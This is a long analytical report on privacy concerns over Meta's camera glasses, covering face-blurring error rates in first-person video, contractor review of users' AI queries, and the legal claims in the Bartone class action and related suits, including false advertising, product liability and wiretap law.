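RetinaFace did so badly partly because developers usually train face detectors on photographs taken at eye level. RoboCap's cameras often filmed faces from above, near the edge of a wide-angle lens that distorted them. Some faces were small and far away, tools or hands partly covered others, and the wearer's head movements blurred the picture. Camera glasses sit at eye level and do not have all these problems, so the 29.8% is not an estimate of how Meta's software performs. But faces can also be hard to detect in footage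 from glasses, because wearers turn their heads quickly, look down at someone on a sofa and walk through dark rooms.

The same detector can do far better on other footage. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024), a collection of more than 200 hours of first-person video, also used RetinaFace. In a sample of 150 typical frames with faces, it found more than 99% of them. In an audit of some of the most challenging material, the figure was just over 87%. These tests are not directly comparable with RoboCap's, but the range suggests that a single success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the footage.

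To teach blurring software to find faces it currently misses, developers need examples in which someone has marked those faces, as RoboCap's annotators did. The people who mark them have to see the faces unblurred. Meta has not said whether any of Sama's annotators did this kind of work. If they did, some of the clear faces they reported seeing may have been left unblurred on purpose.

### Why 99% is not enough

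Imagine a blurring system that catches a face in 99% of frames, and a ten-second clip with 30 frames per second. The clip has 300 frames, with one person's face in all of them. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance that the system would catch every frame is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

On average, the clip would therefore contain three clear frames, and the chance of at least one is about 95%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the system would have to detect the face in about 99.98% of frames.

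Real misses are not independent, because one frame of video looks much like the next. If the detector fails when someone turns sideways, it will probably keep failing until they turn back. The Visual Experience Dataset results also suggest that errors concentrate in difficult material.

One hundred such clips would contain 30,000 frames and 300 misses. If the misses were independent, about 95 clips would contain at least one clear frame, usually only a few. If they were as concentrated as possible, 99 clips would have no clear frames and one would show the person's face for the full ten seconds. The average success rate is 99% in both cases. Real footage falls between the two, so assuming independence probably overstates how many clips show a face and understates how long the face stays visible in those that do.

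Software can repair some of these errors by following a face from frame to frame. RoboCap-10k links its detections forwards and backwards in time and enlarges the blurred area, so a face missed in one frame is still covered by the blur from neighboring frames. This works well for brief gaps, but the software can't follow a face that the detector never finds.

Tracking also can't help with a single photo, which is what Meta usually receives when someone asks about their surroundings. Across a million photos with one face each, a 1% failure rate would leave 10,000 faces visible.

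Even perfect face blurring would leave much of what the workers described visible, including bank cards and naked bodies. Blurring faces and license plates helps conceal identity, but someone who knows the person may still recognize a bedroom or a tattoo.

### From Ego4D to newer blurring methods

Meta has worked on first-person video for years and helped develop some of the methods for hiding people's identities in it. In 2021, when it was still called Facebook, it joined a group of universities to create *Ego4D*, a dataset of around 3,000 hours of everyday activity filmed with wearable cameras.

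Ego4D's camera wearers were volunteers who had given informed consent. The project's general policy let them withdraw, review their own video and remove parts of it. It also required teams to avoid sensitive places and activities. For footage that needed de-identification, some universities used commercial redaction software from brighter.ai, and the University of Bristol used Secure Redact.

People who buy Meta's glasses agree to terms of service, which is a much weaker form of consent than joining a study to make training data. They can delete voice recordings, but Meta offers no equivalent of the Ego4D review, in which participants could look through their footage before researchers used it. Meta had taken part in Ego4D, which had stricter rules for very similar material. This does not establish that Meta broke any law, since rules for academic research are often stricter than those for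 consumer products.

In 2023, Meta researchers released EgoBlur, a model that finds faces and license plates in first-person video. *EgoEMS* (2025), other researchers' dataset of emergency medical work, used EgoBlur first but added a second step because EgoBlur could miss faces that were in profile or partly hidden. The second step finds faces again with a different model and tracks them forward and backward through the video.

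*Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) compared several blurring tools on street scenes. The researchers found that EgoBlur missed many objects at its default threshold of 0.9, so they also ran it at 0.5. A user who kept the default would leave visible some faces or license plates that EgoBlur could detect at a lower threshold.

These findings make the annotators' complaint about visible faces more believable, especially since EgoEMS described similar failures three months before the Swedish investigation. They do not show how often Meta's blurring fails. Meta has not said whether it blurs the glasses footage with EgoBlur, a later version or something else, and it has not published an error rate.

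### What Meta admits and what nobody outside it knows

Meta admits that contractors review some of what people share with Meta AI. People who spoke to journalists described intimate clips, visible faces and pressure on workers to keep quiet, but no court has tested their accounts.

Nobody outside Meta has established which models the labels helped improve. Boxes around objects could help train the assistant's vision system or a separate object detector, and Sama's transcript checks may have been used only to evaluate answers. Meta's dataset records would be better evidence than more interviews with annotators, who saw only their own part of the process.

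The amount of footage is also unknown, and even a rough guess depends heavily on the number of workers. If 100 annotators each handled 100 items a day for 250 days a year, they would get through 2.5 million items. Plaintiffs in another case say Meta and Luxottica sold seven million pairs of glasses in 2025, so that would be about one item for every three pairs. With 1,000 annotators, it would be more than three items per pair. The annotator numbers and workloads are invented, but they show why an individual wearer cannot assume that someone reviewed their recordings, even if the practice was common.

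It is also unclear whose recordings the workers saw. Clips from live AI most likely came from the US or Canada, where Meta offers the feature, but Meta did not tell the Swedish reporters where the annotators' images came from. No published report links any of the Bartone plaintiffs to a clip that a Sama worker described. Bystanders would have even more trouble finding out whether workers saw footage of them, because they have no Meta account in which to look for a recording and may not know when someone filmed them.

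## Whether buyers were deceived about privacy

The buyers' claims concern what Meta told people before they bought the glasses. If Meta advertised more privacy than the glasses provided, buyers overpaid at purchase, so a buyer does not have to show that a worker in Nairobi watched that buyer's footage.

Their argument has four steps:

1. Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you".
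2. A reasonable buyer would take this to mean that strangers would not look at what the glasses record.
3. Strangers did look at some of it.
4. The buyers relied on the promise and paid more than they would have if they had known.

Meta has conceded much of step 3 by admitting that contractors sometimes review what people share with the assistant. It disputes most of the rest. MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?* reports that Meta had filed no formal defense by May 2026, so its arguments are best inferred from its public statements and the usual defenses in advertising cases.

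### What Meta told buyers

In the March complaint, Clarkson Law Firm quotes Meta's advertising from several places.

| Statement | Where it appeared | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| "designed for privacy, controlled by you" | Meta's privacy page for the glasses | Vague, except perhaps "controlled" |
| "You're in control of your data and content" | The same page | Fairly specific |
| "control over what content you choose to share with others, and when" | The same page, about device and app settings | Specific |
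| "Built for your privacy and others' too" | The same page | Vague |
| "take steps to protect people's privacy, like removing key identifiable information" | The same page, about using the camera for AI features | Specific, but hedged |
| "Ray-Ban Meta glasses put you in control of your privacy" | Meta's official store on Amazon | Fairly specific |
| Wearers "can privately view text and multimedia messages" | Meta's announcement of the Display model, September 2025 | Specific, but about the screen |

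The last statement adds little, because Meta was most likely saying that people nearby cannot read the small screen in the lens, which has nothing to do with contractors. The plaintiffs also cite an interview from the same month in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was asked about glasses that see and hear everything. He doubted that they would retain it all and said that "giving people control over that is important". His answer sounds more like an opinion about future products than a description of those on sale.

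Some of this language predates the newer glasses. An earlier Meta page for Ray-Ban Stories, its first camera glasses, explained the capture light under the heading "Built for your privacy and others', too". This helps Meta argue that the phrase refers to visible features of the camera. A more recent version of the privacy page has the heading "Privacy, built in every pair", opens with the capture light, and no longer includes the old slogan. The change doesn't prove that the slogan was false, and federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later fix as proof of earlier wrongdoing.

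The plaintiffs say Meta launched the "designed for privacy" campaign after slow sales in 2024. But their proposed nationwide class covers everyone who bought any of the nine models, and some of those models went on sale in 2023. People who bought the glasses before the campaign began cannot have relied on its slogan.

### What counts as deception in California

The California buyers rely on three statutes. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The False Advertising Law bans untrue or misleading advertising. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act bans, among other things, claiming that a product has qualities it lacks. Buyers from 15 other states have proposed their own subclasses. The buyers also sue for common-law fraud, which is harder to prove because they must show that Meta knew its statements were false or did not care whether they were true.

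A misrepresentation is a false or misleading statement of fact. Even a literally true statement can break the California statutes if it is likely to mislead, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). An omission is a failure to disclose something the seller had a duty to disclose. Sellers are not liable for puffery, which is praise so general that no reasonable buyer would take it as fact, such as "the best coffee in town".

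Courts judge an advertisement by its likely effect on a reasonable consumer. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), a case about a painkiller, a California appeals court described this person as an ordinary member of the public acting reasonably, who need not be an expert but is not unusually gullible. Plaintiffs have to show that the advertisement would probably mislead a significant portion of such people.

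### Is the slogan too vague to be false?

Meta can plausibly call "designed for privacy" puffery. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, treated the grass-seed slogan "Less is More" as puffery but "50% Less Mowing" as a testable claim. Nobody can measure whether a product was "designed for privacy", and Meta could cite the capture light and the app settings as evidence that it was.

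"Controlled by you" is harder to dismiss because it concerns who decides what happens to the recordings, and the neighboring sentence, "You're in control of your data and content", is even harder to dismiss. A wearer who asks the assistant about a photo cannot prevent reviewers from seeing it or Meta from using it for training, so in that respect Meta controls the photo.

The vague phrases may also matter when a court reads them together with the specific ones. In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), a case about a fruit snack for toddlers, the Ninth Circuit said that "nutritious" might be puffery on its own but added to the misleading impression of the packaging as a whole. The Bartone plaintiffs would therefore do better to challenge the whole privacy page than to rely only on its headline.

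The plaintiffs also have to show that a reasonable buyer would read the page as ruling out human review. In the March complaint, they accept that buyers might expect software to process their images, but not that strangers abroad would watch intimate moments. Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026) supports this distinction, noting that many people assume "AI" means only software handles their data. Meta can say that buyers must know the images go somewhere, since the glasses answer questions about them. That is a good answer to a complaint about uploading, but it does not show that buyers would expect people to watch the footage.

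### Can the privacy policy cure the promise?

Meta's main public defense is that it disclosed human review in its policies. California law gives some support to both sides on this.

In *Gerber*, the packaging showed oranges, peaches and other fruits, but the snack contained no juice from any of them. The ingredient list on the side was accurate, but the court held that reasonable consumers should not have to check small print to correct a misleading impression from the front of the box.

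Fifteen years later, in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the same court limited that rule. A buyer complained that shampoo labeled "Nature Fusion" contained synthetic ingredients. The court found the phrase ambiguous, so it also considered the back label, which resolved the ambiguity in the company's favor.

*Whiteside v. Kimberly-Clark* (2024), a dispute over "plant-based" baby wipes, gave a more precise test for when a front label is ambiguous. A label is ambiguous if a reasonable consumer would need more information before deciding what it promised, not merely because someone can find a second meaning in it. The court rejected the claims about packages that had an asterisk by "plant-based" and an explanation on the front, but let the claims about packages without the asterisk continue.

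Meta would therefore like a judge to find "controlled by you" ambiguous, because the judge could then also consider the policies. The plaintiffs would say a promise of control over "your data and content" is clear enough that buyers had no reason to look further.

Even if Meta wins that point, its disclosure has weaknesses. Unlike a back label, which is on the package the shopper is holding, a privacy policy is a separate document that many people first see when they set up a product they have already bought. MediaLaws also points out that the "trained reviewers" passage in Meta's supplemental policy covers voice services but not images or video. Meta's separate AI terms do permit human review, but a buyer would have to find and read those too, so the disclosure defense is stronger for audio than for images or video.

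A recent hearing in another case shows why Meta will still emphasize its terms. In a suit accusing Meta of secretly capturing Facebook users' voiceprints, a federal judge in California called the privacy and use terms "controlling", according to Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*. But that case concerns what users agreed to let Meta collect, while a court in an advertising case starts with what the seller promised.

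The plaintiffs' description of Meta's customers could weaken their case. They say that people distrusted Meta after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and that a change to the glasses' policy in April 2025 increased consumer concern. Meta might reply that such wary buyers would have read the policy. The plaintiffs' best answer is that someone could follow the news about stored recordings and still not know that people watched them.

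### "You, and only you"

Meta could also argue that its promises cover only gallery captures, while the reviewers saw footage from AI use. The headline on the privacy page was not limited to gallery captures, but some of Meta's other statements are. The clearest example is its July 2026 answer about who can see a wearer's photos and videos: "You, and only you — unless you choose to share them."

None of the 19 plaintiffs in the March complaint could have relied on that sentence, because Meta published it about four months after they sued. It could matter to someone who bought the glasses later, or to a court deciding whether to order changes to Meta's current advertising.

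Meta's privacy statement is hard to prove false because it covers only captures "for your gallery", and Meta lists using Meta AI as one way of sharing them. UploadVR reports that the images in the Swedish investigation were queries to the assistant and that the controversy did not involve the ordinary photo and video feature. To disprove the statement, the plaintiffs would need evidence that someone at Meta or a contractor viewed a gallery capture that the wearer had not shared.

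The cloud media setting could support the plaintiffs' claim, because Meta keeps copies of gallery captures on its servers for 30 days when it is on. Published accounts disagree about whether it is on by default. An article on virtual.reality.news cites the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as saying that cloud media is on unless the user turns it off. Engadget describes it as opt-in. Meta says on its help page that users see an explanation and must confirm their choice when they first turn it on, which fits Engadget's account better.

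If the setting were on by default, "unless you choose to share them" would be misleading about where the files go, but that wouldn't prove that anyone looked at them. EFF warns smart-glasses owners in its buyer's guide that they are "likely not the only one who can see" their footage. That warning is about access, though, and Meta could say that its sentence is about who actually sees the photos.

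### "Removing key identifiable information"

The plaintiffs have a stronger case against Meta's statement that it takes steps to protect privacy "like removing key identifiable information" when people use the camera for AI features. The statement appeared on the privacy page before they sued and covers the kind of material the annotators described. It is also specific enough to test by checking whether faces in the pictures are hidden.

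The workers' accounts of failed blurring and visible bank cards support the claim that Meta deceived buyers about privacy. A card usually shows a name and an account number, so it can identify its owner more reliably than a face.

Meta can defend the sentence by pointing to its exact words. "Take steps" is a promise to make an effort, which Meta could keep even if its software sometimes missed a face. "Key" allows Meta to remove only some identifying details. Meta words its FAQ for shop staff even more carefully, saying it takes steps to filter the data "to help prevent identifying information from being reviewed".

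Sama's response was similarly limited. According to Barnes & Thornburg's summary, the company said it was not aware of workflows in which faces remained "consistently unblurred". That would not rule out occasional failures of the kind the annotators described.

The plaintiffs will probably find it easier to prove this sentence misleading than literally false. A reasonable buyer could take "removing" to mean that the software rarely fails. In its 2025 paper on bystanders, Meta also presented the removal of identifying information as its privacy safeguard for AI features that leave the capture light off. The software's reliability is therefore important, because Meta was asking people to accept it in place of a visible signal.

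Meta's error rates would be the best evidence of whether the statement was deceptive. If Meta's tests showed that the software missed one face in a thousand, the statement would be fairly accurate. If they showed that it missed one in five and Meta kept the wording, the plaintiffs would have a strong claim, possibly including fraud. Meta has not published these figures, but the plaintiffs could demand them if the case gets past a motion to dismiss.

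### Did the buyers rely on the advertising?

A buyer who never saw the privacy claims cannot say they influenced the purchase. Bartone bought her glasses on Meta's website, where she could easily have seen the slogan. Canu bought his at a Sunglass Hut store. Their lawyers say in almost identical paragraphs that each "viewed and relied on" the advertising, but they don't say when either bought the glasses or where Canu saw the slogan.

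That could be a problem, because federal procedure requires people alleging fraud to give details. In *Kearns v. Ford Motor Co.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a car buyer's California consumer claims because he had not specified which advertisements he saw, or when. The Bartone plaintiffs quote the advertisements, which puts them in a better position than Kearns. It would still help for Canu's lawyers to say whether he read the website before going to the store.

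*In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) may help the buyers. The California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who had seen a long-running advertising campaign did not have to identify each advertisement that influenced them. It also held that, under the Unfair Competition Law, only the named plaintiffs must show reliance, not every member of the class. But Meta's campaign for the glasses was much shorter than the cigarette companies' decades of advertising, and the quotations come mostly from one web page.

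The buyers do not have to show that the glasses worked badly. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let buyers sue over working locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." because they said they would not have bought the locks without the label. Bartone similarly says she would have paid less for the glasses or not bought them.

To show that privacy matters to buyers in general, the plaintiffs cite a Pew survey in which 52% of Americans said they had decided against a product or service over data protection. They also cite figures showing that 94% of US iPhone users refused tracking when Apple asked them. This is decent evidence that many people would care about human review, but weak evidence that Meta's slogan led people to buy the glasses, because people give up nothing by refusing tracking.

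Meta's record sales are also weak evidence that its privacy promises persuaded buyers. The plaintiffs attribute the sales to those promises, but Meta also released new models in 2025, and many buyers may have wanted a better camera or Oakley frames. How much extra anyone paid because of the promises is a separate question.

### What Meta left out

The buyers also say Meta should have told them about the reviewers, even if everything in its advertising was true. A California seller doesn't have to volunteer every fact a customer might want to know. Under *LiMandri v. Judkins* (1997), a duty to disclose can arise when the seller alone knows an important fact, actively conceals it, or tells only part of the story. The buyers can make a good argument that Meta told only part of the story, because its privacy page described its settings and how it removes identifying information but, they allege,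 did not mention that people review the images.

Meta could rely on *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), in which a chocolate buyer said Mars should have disclosed child labor in its supply chain. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim, partly because the child labor did not affect the chocolate's central function. The Bartone lawyers seem to have had such cases in mind when they argued that the omission affects a "central function" of the glasses and creates a safety risk.

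They support the first argument by saying that anyone who wants to avoid human review is left with ordinary frames with no smart features. This is overstated, because a wearer can take photos and listen to music without asking the assistant about anything. But Meta sells the product as "AI glasses", so a court could reasonably consider the assistant central to it.

The safety argument is more speculative. The plaintiffs mention extortion, stalking and kidnapping, and compare the risk to a breach in which rogue workers at an outsourced vendor sold customer records. That example shows that contractors can misuse data, but the plaintiffs don't say that any Sama worker misused footage from the glasses.

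Meta's FAQ for shop staff complicates both sides' arguments. Meta tells staff that it sometimes uses contractors, so a customer who asked about reviewers could have received an accurate answer. But Meta also tells staff to shift the focus to photo privacy and the capture light. The version on Sunglass Hut's site mentions a change on 27 May 2026, so it does not show what staff knew when Canu bought his pair there.

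### Are the glasses a defective product?

The plaintiffs bring a separate strict product liability claim on behalf of wearers, alleging that the glasses are defective. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be responsible for harm even if it was careful. A wearer does not need to have bought the glasses or believed an advertisement, so the claim could help someone who received them as a gift.

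California courts use two tests for a defective design, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product is defective under the first test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the second, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and if the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

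The plaintiffs use both tests. They say nobody would expect glasses "designed for privacy" to send bedroom footage to strangers. They also say Meta could make the design safer by processing images on the glasses, removing faces and bodies before uploading, asking for consent before sending any item to a reviewer, or letting people use the assistant without entering the review program.

That last option seems the most practical, because Meta would only have to exclude some users' images from review. Processing everything on the glasses would be harder, since a light frame has little room for a battery and powerful chips. The plaintiffs also weaken their description of the defect by saying that the glasses capture "continuous photo and video content" in ordinary use. That roughly describes live AI, but not glasses used to take an occasional photo.

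To prove failure to warn, the wearers must show that Meta knew or could have known of a substantial danger, that ordinary users would not recognize it, and that Meta did not warn them adequately. They say that they would not have used the glasses if Meta had warned them properly, and that clear warnings would have let consumers in general reduce the danger, for example by not wearing the glasses in bedrooms and bathrooms. Meta will presumably say that its policies were the warning, which would make this dispute much the same as the one over fine print.

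Product liability law developed mainly in response to physical dangers such as exploding bottles and faulty machinery. In *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), the California Supreme Court held that strict liability covers physical injury to people and property, but not a buyer's purely financial loss. The wearers in *Bartone* claim loss of privacy and emotional distress, which go beyond financial loss but aren't the physical injuries that strict liability usually covers.

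The defect is also difficult to locate in the glasses themselves, because Meta could stop human review without changing them. If the harm comes from what Meta does with images on its servers, the wearers may be complaining about a service rather than the glasses. Barnes & Thornburg take a view more favorable to the plaintiffs, writing that the device in the bedroom incident "worked exactly as designed" and that the problem is what the design makes possible.

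Courts have become more open to such claims. In 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who sits in the same federal district, let some product claims over social media apps proceed after examining the apps' features one by one. The Bartone plaintiffs can more easily show that they are suing over a product, because glasses are physical objects. But the young people in the social media cases alleged injuries such as eating disorders and self-harm, which fit product law better than the viewing of a private video does.

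### The FTC's orders against Facebook

The plaintiffs also point to Meta's record with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC accused the company, then called Facebook, of misrepresenting how much control people had over their information and of sharing it against their choices. In 2012 Facebook settled by accepting an order that banned misrepresentations about privacy and required clear notices, a privacy program and outside audits.

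In 2019 Meta agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept further restrictions after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 order. According to the plaintiffs, the FTC proposed stricter terms in 2023, alleging that Meta had again failed to comply.

The first case closely resembles Bartone, because both concern promises of control. But the 2012 and 2019 cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether those promises had been deceptive. The FTC also had less to prove than the buyers do, because it doesn't have to show that anyone relied on a statement or lost money.

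The buyers can't enforce the FTC's orders themselves. But it would help their fraud claims to argue that, after two settlements, Meta must have known that a promise of user control needed to be accurate. A judge would be less likely to let them argue that Meta probably deceived people this time because it had done so before.

### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico took its privacy case against Meta to trial, so unlike the FTC settlements, it produced a jury's view of the company's privacy statements. The state sued in 2021 over what Facebook had told the public about data, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026, jurors in Santa Fe found 26 of 29 statements misleading.

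Jurors found willful violations in all five subjects they considered, including users' control of their data, according to Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*. The state's evidence included a 2010 article in which Zuckerberg wrote, "You have control over how your information is shared." Meta later used a very similar line for the glasses, "You're in control of your data and content."

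On 21 October, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty. He wrote, "Facebook promised users that they (the users) controlled their data. This was false" (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

*'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Mathew also found Facebook had continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. Evidence of similar internal warnings about the glasses would greatly help the Bartone plaintiffs, but so far they rely on outside reporting and Meta's public documents.

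New Mexico law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. The jury counted each misleading statement once for every person in the state who might have seen it. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) gives the total as 43,899,720 violations of the rule against unfair or deceptive practices. This produces a maximum of

43,899,720 × $5,000 = $219,498,600,000.

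Mathew reduced that to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The number of violations works out to nearly 1.7 million people per statement, in a state with 2.1 million residents and 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion. Meta had argued for $345 million to $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*.

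Meta says it will win on appeal. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the penalty is most vulnerable because the court counted violations without proof that a particular person saw or relied on a statement. An appeals court could therefore reduce the penalty and still accept that the statements were misleading. Torrez, the state's attorney general, expects an appeal to take three or four years, during which interest accrues at 15% a year.

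The verdict makes it harder for Meta to dismiss promises of user control as empty slogans, since a jury treated similar statements as claims that could mislead people. But it does not bind Judge Chen, who has to apply different laws to statements about a different product. The Bartone buyers must also show that they relied on Meta's statements, which New Mexico did not have to do.

The buyers' claim for money in Bartone is more conventional than New Mexico's. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, criticized the New Mexico calculation for counting the same people repeatedly: "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" In Bartone, each buyer claims to have overpaid once for each pair of glasses.

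## Whether Meta intercepted conversations without consent

The federal Wiretap Act and the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) both let people sue over secretly acquired conversations. Unlike the buyers' claims, which depend on what Meta promised, these claims depend on what the glasses recorded, so people can bring them without having bought a pair or seen an advertisement.

A wearer who deliberately asks the assistant a question has a weak claim under either law. A friend talking in the background has a stronger claim, mainly under California law. A wearer also has a stronger claim if the glasses recorded a conversation when nobody had activated the assistant.

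### Which suits make these claims

Barnes & Thornburg's commentary lists no wiretap claim in the original Bartone complaint of 4 March. The plaintiffs now accuse Meta of intercepting wearers' private moments, but published summaries of the August complaint do not specify which wiretap laws, if any, it relies on, or whether bystanders rely on them too. MLex mentions only "privacy laws". *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a 230-page suit with "wiretap reach". This could be the August complaint or the separate suit that more than 70 users filed in September.

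Other suits from March better show how lawyers frame the claims. In *Beltran v. Meta Platforms* (2026), three buyers from California, New York and Illinois rely on the Wiretap Act, section 631 of CIPA and the Illinois Eavesdropping Act. They sued Sama as well as Meta and Luxottica. Thomas Loeser, one of their lawyers, became a lead lawyer in Bartone in July, so the August complaint may well include similar claims. In *Koshari v. Meta* (2026), a man who was given his glasses relies on the Wiretap Act and Florida law.

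*Canady v. Meta Platforms* (2026) sets out the theory most fully. Peter Canady of New Rochelle, New York, alleges that Meta intercepted owners' recordings, disclosed them to contractors and used them to develop its AI. He brings the federal claim against Meta alone and the CIPA claim against both companies.

Canady's own experience may not fit this theory well. He bought his first pair in February 2023, about eight months before the generation with Meta AI went on sale, according to the dates in his complaint. He bought a second pair in August 2025 but never connected it to the app. The Beltran plaintiffs say recordings reach Meta through the app on the wearer's phone. If they are right, Canady will struggle to show that Meta received anything from his second pair.

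### What the Wiretap Act forbids

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968 and extended it to electronic communications in 1986. Four terms do most of the work:

- **Intercept** means to acquire the contents of a communication using a device, according to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*.
- **Contents** means information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. The date and time of a photo would not normally count.
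- A **party** is someone taking part in the communication, such as the speaker or the intended recipient. The Act does not define the word.
- **Consent** means agreeing to the interception. The Act does not define this either, so courts decide what a person agreed to and whether the agreement covered what happened.

The Act protects three kinds of communication. A wire communication contains a human voice and travels at least partly by wire or cable, as a phone call does. An oral communication is speech by someone who reasonably expects that nobody is intercepting it. An electronic communication is almost any other transfer of data, including text and images.

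To win, the plaintiffs must show that Meta intentionally used a device to acquire the contents of one of these communications and that no exception applies. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) also prohibits using or disclosing contents that one knows, or has reason to know, came from an unlawful interception.

The U.S. Department of Justice takes the position, in an archived manual entry titled *Definition—"Intercept"*, that interception means acquiring a communication while it is taking place. The Ninth Circuit adopted a similar rule for electronic communications in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002). Under that rule, a Sama annotator who opens a stored clip a week later has not intercepted it. The viewing could still be an unlawful use or disclosure, but only if Meta broke the law when it first obtained the recording.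 The federal claim therefore depends mostly on what happened before the clip reached the contractors, although much of the public anger concerns them.

Meta may also rely on an exclusion for equipment that a communications provider uses "in the ordinary course of its business". In a 2013 case about Gmail, a federal judge in San Jose limited this exclusion to interceptions that help provide the service or are incidental to it. Meta needs the wearer's voice to answer a question, but it does not need to keep the recording for a year to do so.

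### What California forbids

Two sections of CIPA, a 1967 California law, matter most here. Section 631 mainly covers outsiders who tap a line or read a message on its way to someone else. Section 632 covers recording or eavesdropping on confidential conversations, including those between people in the same room.

| | Wiretap Act | CIPA section 631 | CIPA section 632 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Acquiring a communication's contents with a device; using or disclosing contents obtained unlawfully | Tapping a line; reading a message in transit; using what was learned; helping someone else do any of this | Recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation with a device |
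| Whose consent makes it lawful | One party's, unless the purpose is a crime or tort | Every party's | Every party's |
| Can a participant break it? | Only if the purpose is a crime or tort | Generally not | Yes |
| Main difficulty for the plaintiffs | The wearer's consent, and Meta's own role in the exchange | Showing that Meta read the message in transit | Showing that Meta intended to record a confidential conversation |

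Canady and Beltran both rely on section 631, which may be the wrong choice. When Canady's complaint quotes the section, it omits the requirement that someone read the message while it is "in transit" or being sent or received in California. Plaintiffs have struggled to meet that requirement. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), a clinic had put Meta's tracking code on its website, and Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the clinic because the evidence did not show that Meta had read the data before receiving it. Meta could likewise argue that its software analyzes a wearer's recording only after Meta receives it.

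Section 632 has no such requirement. Under the California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024), a conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that anyone in it wants it kept between them. It is not confidential if the participants "may reasonably expect that the communication may be overheard or recorded".

The California Supreme Court's *Flanagan v. Flanagan*, a 2002 decision about recorded family phone calls, settled how to apply this definition. A conversation is confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it, even if that participant doesn't expect the others to keep it secret. Someone who tells a friend gossip, knowing the friend will probably repeat it, can therefore still object to a recording.

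A stricter rule for calls involving a cellular or cordless phone requires everyone's consent to a recording, even if the conversation is not confidential (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2021). Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications* describes the ruling that applied this rule to people on the call as well as to outsiders. The rule could help wearers whose glasses recorded them on the phone.

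### One person's consent or everyone's

Under federal law, recording a conversation is usually lawful if one participant consents. Congress's findings in the 1968 Wiretap Act described the danger as interception without any participant's consent. The reasoning is that anyone who confides in another person already risks that person passing it on.

Before 1967, California also allowed people to record phone calls with one participant's consent. Lawmakers changed the rule because they considered recording a conversation different from repeating it. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the California Supreme Court explained that a friend who repeats a conversation gives a secondhand account, while a hidden listener or machine captures the words themselves, and the speaker loses control over who hears them. The complaint about the glasses raises much the same concern, that a conversation in someone's kitchen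 could end up as an audio file in Nairobi.

Under an exception to the federal rule, one person's consent is not enough if the interception was "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a civil wrong, such as trespass or invasion of privacy. Canady relies on this exception and names intrusion into private life, conversion (wrongfully taking someone's property) and eavesdropping as the criminal or tortious acts.

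The crime or tort must be something beyond the recording itself. In *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a case about a television reporter who secretly filmed telephone psychics at work, the Ninth Circuit said that the test is what the person making the recording intended to do with it. It would not be enough to allege that Meta made recordings merely to eavesdrop. Canady would do better to argue that Meta collected them to show people's private lives to strangers.

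Meta will say its purpose was to answer questions and build a better product. Federal judges in California have disagreed about whether such a motive defeats the exception. Some have found that a company trying to make money is not trying to commit a tort. Others have allowed claims where the company planned to combine the data with user profiles. Plaintiffs suing over tracking code on hospital websites can point to a federal law that makes it a crime to disclose certain medical information. Owners of smart glasses have no law that fits their case as well, so this exception is probably the weakest part of the federal claim.

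### Pictures without sound

Neither wiretap law fits silent video or photographs well. A woman undressing in a bedroom is not speaking to anyone, so there may be no oral communication to intercept. In *United States v. Koyomejian* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the Wiretap Act does not regulate silent video surveillance.

The Act mentions images only in its definition of an electronic communication. The transfer of a photo from the glasses to Meta probably qualifies, but Meta is the recipient, which raises its defense that it was a party to the communication.

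California appeals courts have disagreed about whether section 632 covers images. In *People v. Gibbons* (1989), the court applied it to a man who had secretly videotaped himself having sex, treating sex as a form of communication. In *People v. Drennan* (2000), which involved a school superintendent who had hidden a camera in a principal's office, another court held that the section does not cover pictures without sound. *Drennan* fits the ordinary meaning of "eavesdrop" better, and a judge would probably follow it for a single photo.

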